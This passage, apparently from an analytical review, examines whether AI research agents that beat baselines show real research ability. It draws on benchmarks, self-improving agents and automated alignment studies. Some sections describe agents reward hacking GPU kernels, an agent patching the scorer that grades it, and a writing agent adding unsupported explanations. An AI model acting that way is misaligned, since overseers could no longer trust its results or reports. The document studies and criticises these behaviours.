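The submissions also combine several changes, matching 3.13 families on average. Of the 263 submissions, 253 changed the length of training or how often the program saves. At least 112 of the 122 that changed the learning procedure therefore also changed one of these, so we can't tell from their scores which change helped. If agents changed the learning procedure mainly on tasks with room for large gains, part of the gap also comes from the tasks.

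The line between the two sides is debatable in places. The classification counts new training data as a change to how the model learns, but elsewhere in the paper Chi and colleagues treat data and algorithms as separate levels, and they criticise other benchmarks that agents can win by assembling data. Only 21 submissions changed the data, so moving them to the other side would not change the counts much. Some of the language model's labels are probably also wrong, and a person would have to read a sample of the edits to estimate how many.

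The share of submissions that changed the learning rose from 8% at the lowest level of reasoning effort to 64% at the highest. Chi and colleagues conclude that effort raises scores mostly by making agents attempt such changes, and less by making the attempts better. The 8% figure is unreliable because only the three GPT-5.6 models ran at the lowest level, and it represents about two submissions. But the share was still only 39% at the next level, where all five models ran, so the rise itself looks real. Their explanation of the scores still needs to be tested by checking whether submissions that changed the learning scored about the same at every level of effort.

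### Two wins that changed the task

The largest gains in AI4AI-Bench came on the pruning and Sokoban tasks. On both, some agents won by replacing the type of method they had been asked to improve.

The original pruning code makes a single pass with no training. One agent brought perplexity down to just over 13 by replacing that pass with three stages. The first uses a different rule to choose which weights to remove and to adjust the ones that remain. The second trains the pruned model layer by layer to imitate the unpruned model, and the third trains the whole model for 666 steps with the same goal.

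On Sokoban, the agents with perfect scores trained models to imitate the best moves instead of using reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error). One also used DAgger, in which the partly trained model plays and a solving program supplies the correct move for each position the model reaches. This helps because a model trained only on perfect play has no examples of what to do after its own mistakes.

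There is a good case for counting both results. The pruning task's rules allow added training as long as the final model has the required share of weights removed. The Sokoban instructions describe reinforcement learning as the reference method but don't require it. The evaluator tested the finished models on material held back until scoring. The agents also did some careful work. For example, when the first attempt at the pruning pipeline had a perplexity of 572, the agent traced this to a step that overwrote the input of the model's first layer.

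One objection to these gains is that the new methods don't do the same job as the old ones. People choose one-shot pruning to avoid retraining, so the three-stage pipeline should be compared with other methods that prune and retrain. Reinforcement learning is most useful for tasks such as booking flights, where there is no program that calculates the right move for a model to copy. Anyone who has a program that solves Sokoban doesn't need a language model to play it. Chi and colleagues argue that better training algorithms matter because every later training run benefits from them, but later runs would benefit very little from a collection of solved Sokoban puzzles.

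These results seem to be evidence that agents can find an effective way to reach a goal within the rules. They are not evidence of a better one-shot pruning rule or a better reinforcement learning algorithm, and a benchmark meant to measure such improvements should score them separately.

For pruning, the pipeline changed the choice of weights and also added training, so its final score doesn't show how much each contributed. Giving the same additional training to the model that the original code pruned would separate the two effects.

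### Free editing against ordinary tuning

An agent that can rewrite the code may still do no better than a program that only adjusts the settings. Ferreira, Wobbe and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Can LLMs Beat Classical Hyperparameter Optimization Algorithms?*, using Karpathy's autoresearch task, in which an agent edits the training code of a small language model. They extracted 14 settings from the code automatically, including learning rates, batch sizes and the number of layers, and chose a range for each by hand.

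Two of the standard tuning methods they tested were CMA-ES and TPE. CMA-ES draws settings from a bell-shaped distribution, then shifts and reshapes it towards the settings that worked. TPE builds one statistical model of the settings that did well and another of those that did badly, and tries settings that look more like the good ones.

Every method got 24 hours of training time on one GPU, split into five-minute runs, and Ferreira and colleagues repeated each search with three seeds. They did not count the time the language models spent generating answers, which favours the agents. The metric is the number of bits the trained model uses to encode each byte of validation text, so lower is better. The original settings score about 0.991.

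| Search method | What it may change | Best score, mean ± standard deviation | Runs that ran out of memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| CMA-ES with Claude Opus 4.6 | 14 settings | 0.9739 ± 0.0012 | 17% |
| TPE | 14 settings | 0.9768 ± 0.0019 | 11% |
| Agent with Claude Opus 4.6 | Any training code | 0.9770 ± 0.0027 | 5% |
| CMA-ES | 14 settings | 0.9785 ± 0.0036 | 16% |
| Agent with Qwen3.5-27B | Any training code | 0.9814 ± 0.0046 | 12% |
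| Random choice | 14 settings | 0.9873 ± 0.0021 | 56% |
| Agent with Qwen3.5-27B | 14 settings | 0.9904 ± 0.0002 | 1% |

Chi and colleagues cite this study as showing that an agent's edits perform worse than CMA-ES and TPE. That fits the means for Qwen3.5-27B, a mid-sized open model, but not those for Opus 4.6, which did slightly better than CMA-ES and differed from TPE by only 0.0002, about a tenth of the standard error of that difference. Even Qwen's deficit against TPE is only about 1.6 standard errors. Ferreira and colleagues also write that code editing doesn't close the gap to the standard methods, but the results are too close to support a claim that strong.

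The study still shows how a gain could be misattributed. TPE improved the score by about 0.014 by changing only the settings, and the Opus agent, which could edit the whole training script, improved it by the same amount. Without the TPE result, a reader might credit the agent's gain to clever new code.

The agent may have done more than tune, despite the tie, because different changes can produce equal gains. A direct test would be to tune the agent's finished code with TPE and compare the result with the tuned original. If the agent's code did better, its edits would have added something that tuning could not.

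The best result came from combining CMA-ES, which ran the search, with a language model that was given its internal state on 30% of the runs and could override its proposal. In one case, CMA-ES proposed a batch of 133,143 tokens and a small open model changed this to 131,072, a power of two, which suits the hardware better. A statistical method would need many runs to learn such details. With Qwen3.5-27B, raising the model's share of the choices from 30% to 50% improved the score slightly, from 0.9763 to 0.9746, but at 80% the score worsened to 0.9902. The tests at 50% and 80% used only two seeds.

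These results all come from one small model trained for five minutes at a time, and the validation score both guided the search and served as the final result. The agents also had no tools for looking things up. A newer agent with a longer budget might outperform TPE, and the best settings for five minutes of training may be poor for a week of training.

### Taking a method apart

How far the score falls when an ablation study removes one part can depend on which other parts are present. Suppose an agent gives the animal-photograph program a new loss function and also trains it for longer. Write $s_{00}$ for the accuracy of the original program, $s_{10}$ for the program with only the new loss, $s_{01}$ for longer training alone, and $s_{11}$ for both. The invented results are

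$$s_{00}=90.0,\qquad s_{10}=90.2,\qquad s_{01}=90.5,\qquad s_{11}=91.5.$$

The total gain is 1.5 points. Removing the new loss from the full version lowers the score by $s_{11}-s_{01}=1.0$ point, and removing the longer training lowers it by $s_{11}-s_{10}=1.3$. These add up to 2.3, more than the whole gain. Added to the original separately, the new loss gains 0.2 points and the longer training gains 0.5, for a sum of 0.7. The other 0.8 points appear only when both changes are present, so there is no single correct way to divide the credit between them.

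If two parts do the same job, removing either one may change nothing, because the other still does it. A standard ablation study, which removes one part at a time, would then make both parts look useless, even though removing them together would eliminate the gain.

Testing every combination of $k$ changes solves this problem, but it takes $2^k$ versions of the program. With three changes, about the average number of families in an AI4AI-Bench submission, there are eight versions. The baseline and the finished method already have scores, so six versions remain. At up to twelve GPU hours each, they would take up to 72 GPU hours for a single seed.

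One seed is rarely enough to detect the separate parts of a gain, because each part is smaller than the whole. The number of runs needed is proportional to $(\sigma/\delta)^2$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation across runs and $\delta$ is the size of the effect, so a part that provides a third of the gain takes nine times as many runs to detect as the whole.

Selection can make a useless part of a method look useful. The finished method won the search partly because its score was lucky. When a researcher removes a part and reruns the program, some of that luck disappears and the score tends to fall, even if the part did nothing. Rerunning the full method with new seeds before comparing it with the reduced versions removes the luck that came from training. Luck with the test examples may remain unless the comparison uses fresh data.

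Ablations can also mislead if the agent tuned the settings for the full method, because those settings may be wrong for a reduced version. An ablation that removes everything new leaves the old method with settings chosen for the new one, which makes it a weak baseline. A paper that claims a new idea needs both an equally tuned baseline, to show whether the old method could have reached the same score, and ablations, to show which of the new parts matter.

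In an automated system such as Jr. AI Scientist, the written description of the method may be wrong, and ablations planned from it may then test a part that didn't produce the gain. Miyai and colleagues also found that when a table showed better results for the new method, the writing agent tended to add a plausible explanation without evidence. The system cannot check why a change works, and ablations only partly help, since they can show that a part matters without showing why.

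A simple comparison is sometimes more informative than an ablation. On the AI4AI-Bench task of averaging 72 image models, one agent first built a test program that scored a combination in 0.38 seconds instead of about 190. On the agent's sample of images, a plain average of all 72 models reached 68.8%. A greedy method, which adds models one at a time and keeps those that help, reached 70.25%, while coefficients learned by gradient-based training, a much more elaborate approach, reached 70.2%. Without the greedy result, the learned coefficients might have looked like the source of the gain.

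### Other data, rivals and measures

A gain may not hold elsewhere even when we know which part produced it. Besides noting the missing comparisons with rival methods, the AI reviewers at Agents4Science criticised Jr. AI Scientist's papers for giving little reason why the new methods should work. Miyai and colleagues accepted this criticism and added that successes found by chance might not generalise to other datasets. They had not prompted the system to look for methods that generalise.

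Testing a method on other data means freezing its code, then running it and the baseline on datasets not used in the search. If each dataset needs its own settings, both methods should get the same amount of tuning on each one. A method that beats the baseline on most of these datasets is worth more than one with a larger gain on the original dataset.

Besides ranking the agent's method against rivals, a researcher can add the agent's change to a newer, stronger method and see whether it still helps. Often it won't, because the newer method already fixes the same weakness in another way. Gains can also shrink as models get larger, as the newer optimisers' advantage over AdamW did.

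A gain on the benchmark's measure may not carry over to what people want. In one AI4AI-Bench task, an image generator learns to produce pictures that a fixed program rates as attractive, and the final score comes from the same kind of rating. The original code scores 5.84, and Claude Opus 5 at its highest effort reached 17.7. This doesn't show that people would find the new images three times as attractive, because training against a rating program can exploit its quirks. Chi and colleagues also record whether the images match their prompts and how much they differ from one another. These measurements help detect such exploitation but don't count towards the score.

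### A research agent as the baseline

The most thorough test of transfer so far started from a research agent's own code instead of a baseline paper. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that repeatedly rewrites such an agent. It tests each version on a set of research tasks with the same budget, and keeps a version only if its solutions score better on data the agent never sees. The first version was a simplified form of AIDE, one of the agents compared in *FML-bench*.

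In eight days, the system proposed 99 rewrites and accepted seven. The agent's average grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778. About a quarter of the rejected rewrites that received a grade had beaten the current version on the scores the agents could see, but those gains didn't carry over to the hidden data.

Part of the rise may come from a repair to the scoring. The scoring program for one task failed completely whenever a single test case crashed, and the final agent includes a patch that prevents this. Srikanth and colleagues present the patch as a sign of good behaviour, since the agent repaired the evaluation instead of exploiting it. But such a repair can raise a grade even if the research is no better, so the grades on these tasks are weak evidence of a better agent.

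The results on four other benchmarks are much better evidence, because they had no influence on which rewrites were kept. The table, from September 2026, compares the starting agent with two of its successors and with an agent that Weco AI, the company behind the study, had developed over two years. Higher is better throughout, and the ± figures are standard errors.

| Benchmark | Starting agent | Version 47 | Version 85 (final) | Weco's own agent |
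|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALE-Bench (contest programming) | 1536 ± 33 | 1713 ± 26 | 1790 ± 9 | 1511 ± 35 |
| MLE-Bench (data-science competitions) | 0.678 ± 0.006 | 0.730 ± 0.005 | 0.722 ± 0.011 | 0.708 ± 0.007 |
| *FML-bench* (research code), % | 15.0 ± 0.9 | 19.7 ± 1.2 | 19.9 ± 1.1 | 19.6 ± 1.0 |
| WeatherBench 2 (forecasting) | 0.262 ± 0.205 | 0.798 ± 0.003 | 0.793 ± 0.005 | 0.404 ± 0.193 |

The final agent beats the starting agent on all four benchmarks, so the improvement carried over. It clearly beats Weco's own agent only on ALE-Bench. The two are level on FML-bench and close on MLE-Bench. The forecasting benchmark is a single task with three runs per agent. Both rewritten agents found much the same solution in every run, while the other two found a comparable one at most once.

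The gain also carried over to other language models. The search used Gemini 3 Flash, but the final agent did better than the starting one on ALE-Bench with GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 too. On MLE-Bench the gains were smaller, and with Fable 5 the difference was within one standard error.

The cause of the improvement is less clear. One likely cause is that the final agent reads a short summary of its earlier attempts. The starting agent put its full history into every prompt, and some of its runs ended early because the history no longer fit in the prompt. Shorter prompts cost less, so a fixed budget pays for more attempts. Lower cost can't be the whole explanation, because the agent also improved on *FML-bench*, which limits the number of steps instead of the cost.

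Srikanth and colleagues say they don't know which components matter, or whether some are unused leftovers. They did settle the question for one component, a rule meant to stop the final agent from choosing a solution with a lucky score. They replayed the rule over the finished runs and found that it had never changed the choice. This kind of check takes almost no computing time.

### Fast alone, slower in use

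Srikanth and colleagues also tested whether faster GPU kernels stay fast when people use them. Each agent optimised kernels for speed in isolation. The researchers then put the kernels into programs that train three kinds of model and measured the speed-up for 38 combinations of kernel and training program.

A combination counted as reward hacking if the kernel was more than 1.02 times as fast as the original in isolation, but it crashed or less than half of that speed-up carried over to training. The rate was 55% for the starting agent, 39% for both version 47 and Weco's own agent, and 32% for the final agent.

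With 38 combinations, these rates correspond to 21, 15, 12 and 15 cases. The drop from 21 to 12 is probably more than chance, but the final agent leads Weco's own by only three cases. An agent may also look better on this measure because it finds fewer speed-ups, since a kernel that is no faster in isolation can't count as reward hacking. The average speed-up delivered in training would be a useful second figure.

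"Reward hacking" may be the wrong name for some of the cases. If a kernel takes up a fraction $f$ of the training time and becomes $k$ times as fast, the whole program becomes

$$\frac{1}{(1-f)+f/k}$$

times as fast. A kernel that uses 10% of the time and doubles its speed makes the program only about 1.05 times as fast, even if the kernel is perfectly sound. If the speed-up in training refers to the whole program, many honest kernels would fail the test. A kernel may also slow down because the training program uses inputs of a different size or competes for memory.

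The reason for a gain matters less than the result to someone who wants to train a model faster. Even with the final agent, about a third of the combinations lost most of their advantage in training or crashed, so it is worth timing a new kernel inside the program that will use it.

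## What does beating a baseline say about the ability to do research?

A research agent that beats a baseline paper has shown it can work with other people's code, run experiments and find a change that raises a score. People made several harder decisions before the agent started, and a higher score is little evidence that the agent could have made them.

| Part of a research project | Who handles it in a typical baseline task |
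|---|---|
| Choosing a question | Whoever picks the paper |
| Deciding how to measure success | The paper's authors, or whoever sets the task |
| Finding an approach that works at all | The paper's authors |
| Writing code and running experiments | The agent, starting from code that already works |
| Improving the method | The agent |
| Choosing rival methods for comparison | Usually nobody, since the baseline is the only rival |
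| Explaining why the new method works | The agent, if it writes a paper, but the explanation doesn't affect the score |
| Noticing that the metric is wrong | Nobody, unless a person checks |

The third row helps more than it may seem. An agent with a baseline paper knows that the paper's method works on this dataset and can always go back to it, whereas a researcher with a new idea often doesn't know whether any version of it will work, and may spend months finding out that none does.

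A baseline task can penalise an agent for noticing a bad metric. An agent that recognised and avoided the batch error in GL-MCM would have looked worse than one that made it.

### Is improving a known method research?

Miyai and colleagues argue that it is, at least in fields where researchers mainly try to raise performance on known tasks. Anthropic makes a broader version of this argument in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), an account of how the company uses its own models in research. According to Anthropic, ideas as important as the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, arrive years apart. In between, researchers mostly scale something up, see what breaks, fix it and try again, and agents are good at this kind of work. Anthropic sells such agents, but the description fits much of machine learning. Chi and colleagues name the optimiser Adam as a method that has benefited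 every training run since, and Adam began as an improvement on older optimisers, so work on a baseline task can still produce an important idea.

The goal of beating a baseline doesn't encourage large changes. A small adjustment is usually the quickest way to a higher score, and a system that stops at its first gain has no reason to try anything larger. AI reviewers called Jr. AI Scientist's papers incremental, and most submissions in AI4AI-Bench did not change the learning method.

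These positions are compatible. Most published research improves on something, and much of it is useful. But a human researcher also chooses which method to improve and judges whether the improvement matters. The remaining disagreement is about how much of a researcher's value lies in those choices.

### People as the yardstick

Beating a baseline doesn't show that an agent is better than a person at the same task. Chi and colleagues write that their baseline "makes no claim about where human performance lies". A specialist with the same four hours might have done better or worse than all the agents in AI4AI-Bench.

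RE-Bench (2024) addressed this by having human experts and agents start from the same code and work for the same length of time on seven problems in machine-learning engineering. Its agents are long out of date, but the design is still useful. However, the winner may depend on the time limit, because an agent can run many experiments while a person is still reading the code, and the person may make better use of a second day. In *MLRC-Bench*, Zhang, Khalifa and colleagues (2025) also object that six of the seven problems concern language modelling.

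Zhang and colleagues took seven tasks from research competitions at recent conferences. The tasks include predicting rainfall from satellite data and making an image model forget some of its training examples. For each task, they gave the agent a working baseline to edit and scored the results on a scale where the baseline gets 0 and the top human entry gets 100. The best agent, which ran on an early version of Gemini 2.0 Pro, averaged 9.3, even though the researchers counted only the best of its eight attempts at each task.

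Most of that average came from rainfall prediction, where the agent scored 43.1. On the other six tasks it averaged 3.7. Zhang and colleagues suspect that agents did well on rainfall because similar solutions were easy to find online. One bad result can also greatly lower an average on this scale. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the best or joint best score on four of the seven tasks, but it averaged −5.2 because it scored −94.7 on the forgetting task.

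The human standard here is very demanding. It is the top entry from a whole field of competitors, who usually have weeks or months, while the agent had five hours for most attempts. The 9.3 therefore doesn't mean that the agent had 9% of a typical researcher's ability. The figure also reflects the models of the time, since this agent fixed only 17.2% of the errors it met when running code.

Zhang and colleagues also tested whether better ideas would help by giving GPT-4o ideas from strong competition entries and published papers. Its average fell from 5.4 to 3.5. In a separate test with repeated attempts, human ideas made at least one modest success more likely. Both results are plausible if the agent often failed to turn good ideas into working code.

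### Novelty and gain

A gain over a baseline is also poor evidence that the idea behind it is new. Zhang and colleagues had another language model, OpenAI's o1, describe the idea in each agent's program and rate its innovativeness from 1 to 5. The rank correlation between these ratings and the programs' measured performance was −0.06, where 1 would mean that programs rated more innovative always did better and 0 would mean no consistent relationship.

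This result may understate the value of new ideas, because most of the agents' programs barely improved on the baseline, which leaves little difference in performance for any rating to predict, and o1 may not be a good judge of novelty. It is still a good reason not to substitute one measure for the other, since o1 often rated the agents' programs favourably even though they generally did worse than the baseline on the objective measures, which included running time and simplicity.

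### From 3 times to 52 times in a year

Anthropic gives each new Claude model some code that trains a small AI model and asks Claude to make the code run as fast as possible while passing the same correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 made it about 3 times as fast on average in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. According to Anthropic, a skilled human researcher would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

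Anthropic reported all these figures itself and doesn't say how many people the human figure is based on or how long the models worked. It warns that the multiple depends on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves, and that it shouldn't be read as a speed-up of real training. The comparison between models on the same code is more informative, and the rise from 3 to 52 times is too large to dismiss. The comparison with people covers only a working day, and a person with a month might get far beyond 4 times.

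Anthropic also describes a freer project, in which agents studied whether a weak model can supervise a stronger one. The score measured how much the strong model closed the gap between the weak model's performance and its own performance after training on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week. The agents closed 97%, using 800 hours of combined working time and about $18,000. Their result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models.

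Anthropic calls this open-ended research, but *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) lists it among verifiable tasks because an automatic score determined success. The agents designed every experiment, but people had chosen the problem and the scoring. By that standard, a baseline task is not open-ended either, even if the agent can edit the code freely.

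### Choosing the method but not the goal

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, gave agents similar freedom. They studied ten ways language models misbehave, such as deceiving users, agreeing with users' mistakes (sycophancy) or complying with disguised harmful requests. For each failure, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 had up to 48 hours to find a training method that reduced it in a small open model. Each attempt trained the model for about half an hour on one GPU, and the agents shared their results on a leaderboard.

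Three to five benchmarks measured each failure. If a method closes a share $c_i$ of the distance to a perfect score on benchmark $i$, its overall score is the geometric mean

$$\left(c_1 c_2 \cdots c_n\right)^{1/n},$$

which is zero if any benchmark stays at its starting level. A method that closes half the distance on two benchmarks and nothing on a third scores 0, where an ordinary average would give 33%. An agent therefore has to improve on all of them.

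The top method for each of the ten failures also reduced that failure on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The methods chosen for further testing worked on models up to 4.7 times as large and reduced nearly all the failures in simulated conversations. But when Chen and colleagues had agents optimise only one benchmark, the improvement did not generalise. Improvements found by systems such as AutoSOTA, which works on one number per paper, may not generalise either.

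For comparison, 28 people with an average of two and a half years in AI safety research each spent up to eight hours developing a method for one of seven failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average.

The agents tried roughly 150 methods per failure, learned from the results and kept the best. The human researchers submitted 30 ideas in total, a little over four per failure, and couldn't revise them because they never saw how they performed. If every idea were equally good and the scores differed only by luck, the best of the 154 or so ideas for each failure would come from the agents 97% of the time, and the agents would win all seven contests about 82% of the time. Their seven wins are therefore weak evidence that a typical idea from an agent is better than a typical human one.

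Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison either. They conclude that agents can supply promising methods for people to refine, on a scale that people can't match. Part of the advantage is low cost. An agent cost about $4 per hour in model time, not counting GPUs, while the researchers earned $150 per hour.

Chen and colleagues had agents run 30 searches that began with one of the human proposals and 30 that didn't, and both groups did about equally well. They suggest that current agents may not need guidance from experienced researchers. That conclusion seems too broad, because people had already chosen the failures and checked the benchmarks, and the agents could drop the human idea after a fair trial. The experiment does suggest that a starting idea adds little once somebody has fixed the goal and the measurement.

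The agents' own ideas were mostly conventional. For sycophancy, 98% of their methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, a variation on a published technique. In two further experiments, Chen and colleagues accepted only methods that a language model rated as novel. The winning method's novelty rating rose from 39 to 64 for sycophancy and from 42 to 66 for power seeking. The human ideas were rated 36 and 41. Scores on the target benchmarks stayed the same or improved, but in simulated conversations the novel method did much better on power seeking and worse on sycophancy.

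Chen and colleagues limit their claims to failures that benchmarks or automated audits can measure. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that alignment research also involves important tasks where success is hard to judge. Automated work on those tasks could look convincing but contain critical errors that neither people nor agents notice.

### Research without a score

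Kirgis and colleagues tested agents on research questions that had no score to improve. They gave an agent the central question from each of two unpublished conference submissions, but not the paper itself. The original authors then reviewed the agent's paper as they would review a submission. Since neither study was public, the agent couldn't look up the answer or remember it from training.

One question was about controlling the personas that language models adopt. The other, about models that work on tables, was how to detect that new data no longer resemble the data a model was built for. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8, the same model Chen and colleagues used. They had six days, $3,000 of model time, rented GPUs and web access.

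The agents reviewed the literature and did all the engineering, including repairing faulty GPU environments and running hundreds of experiments. People had to step in only for a bug in the surrounding software, a deadline extension and a request for clearer writing. This surprised most of the collaborators Kirgis and colleagues had surveyed beforehand. Nine of the eleven had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve.

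The original authors rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. They found the agents' first hypotheses reasonable and similar to their own early ideas, but the agents gave up on them after small tests on artificial or hand-picked data. The agent working on personas planned about 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. The other agent discarded six approaches within fourteen hours, then wrote a paper arguing that nothing inside the model could provide the signal the agent was looking for. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed that paper, called this reasoning a "'proof by example' fallacy".

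In a baseline task, an idea that fails gets a low score and the agent tries another. Here the agents had to decide whether an idea was wrong or the experiment was too small to tell, and they often decided too early. Feedback from their own AI reviewer didn't correct this. The reviewer never accepted a draft in fifteen rounds, and the agents mostly responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. Both agents used less than half of their model budget.

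The evidence comes from only two papers, and the agents had to submit a paper even if they had no answer. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, had already answered the same questions themselves, and coauthored the evaluation. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some members of the core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without limit. However, bias probably doesn't explain the rejections, because AI reviewers had raised many of the same objections. When GPT-5.6 Sol used OpenAI's own software to try the question about tables, it found a more realistic dataset but otherwise failed in much the same ways, and it spent its $3,000 in just over two days.

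The same model did well for Chen and colleagues, so the lack of a score is a likely reason for the difference, but there are others. Chen's agents shared their results, began each attempt in a fresh session and trained models for only half an hour at a time. They were also judged by benchmarks rather than by an expert.

The AI Scientist's workshop success is consistent with these rejections. The workshop accepted 70% of submissions, and Yamada and colleagues had picked the most promising work at every stage. They judged that none of their three submissions was good enough for the main conference.

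Anthropic has tried to measure research judgement separately. It took 129 moments from real work sessions in which a researcher had gone off course, and asked Claude models what they would do next. A separate Claude, which could see how the session ended, compared each suggestion with the researcher's choice. It preferred Opus 4.5's suggestion 51% of the time and Mythos Preview's 64%. But on 127 other moments, where the researcher had made a strong choice, it preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. If that 20% rate applies to Mythos Preview, more than about two thirds of the researchers' decisions would have to be weak for the model to beat them overall.

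### From a higher score to faster research

Even if agents become far better than people at improving a given program, the effect on research as a whole depends on how much of the work they speed up. Amdahl's law, which gives the overall speedup from a faster kernel inside a training program, applies here too. The table shows how many times as fast a whole project becomes if the rest of the work takes as long as before.

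| Share of the work that agents speed up | That share 4 times as fast | 52 times as fast | Instant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.6 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 80% | 2.5 | 4.6 | 5 |
| 95% | 3.5 | 14.6 | 20 |

If agents handle half of a project, raising their speedup on that half from 4 to 52 times makes the whole project only 23% faster. At that point, a better result on the training-code task would hardly speed up the project, and automating something else would help more.

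The formula assumes that people do the same work as before, which isn't quite true. When experiments take less effort, researchers run more of them and take on jobs they would have skipped. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes to Anthropic's software, which the engineer in charge estimated would have taken a person four years. The fixes were valuable, but nobody would have spent four years on them, so the estimate doesn't mean that Anthropic's research moved ahead by four years.

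Anthropic's measurements of its own staff have the same difficulty. In the second quarter of 2026, a typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024, but Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. In a March survey of 130 research staff, the median respondent estimated that they could produce about four times as much with Mythos Preview as without AI. Anthropic expects the true figure was somewhat lower. The extra code has also made human code review a bottleneck, as Amdahl's law predicts.

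In its July 2026 assessment of Claude Opus 5, Anthropic writes that the model is "not close to substituting" for its research scientists and engineers. It also judges that the model doesn't cross the company's threshold for a dramatic acceleration attributable to AI. Anthropic had recorded the 52-fold speed-up three months earlier, so a very large gain on such a task doesn't necessarily mean that research overall has accelerated enough to cross that threshold.

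Baseline tasks also come from research where feedback is fastest. Chen and colleagues could test about 150 methods per failure because training with each one took half an hour. They expect some failures of more capable models to appear only over days of work, so each test would take far longer and an agent could try far fewer ideas. They worry that safety research could then fall behind capabilities research, where feedback is easier to get.

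In a test closer to real model development, they gave Claude Sonnet 5 about 60 hours to create training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, which had received some but not most of its alignment training. The resulting model scored 65% on an automated audit of the ten failures, and the released Opus 4.8, with Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72%. This is impressive for about 2,400 training examples. But the agent was optimising for that same audit, while the released model's training had to cover much more than the ten failures. The scores therefore don't show that the agent did nearly all of the original team's work.

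Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows how much of AI development depends on open-ended research and how much consists of raising well-defined scores. If Anthropic is right that most progress is incremental, agents that are good at baseline tasks could speed up AI development considerably without choosing good research questions. Researchers could test this directly by assigning agents to some projects and not to others, then comparing how long each group takes to reach results of similar value.
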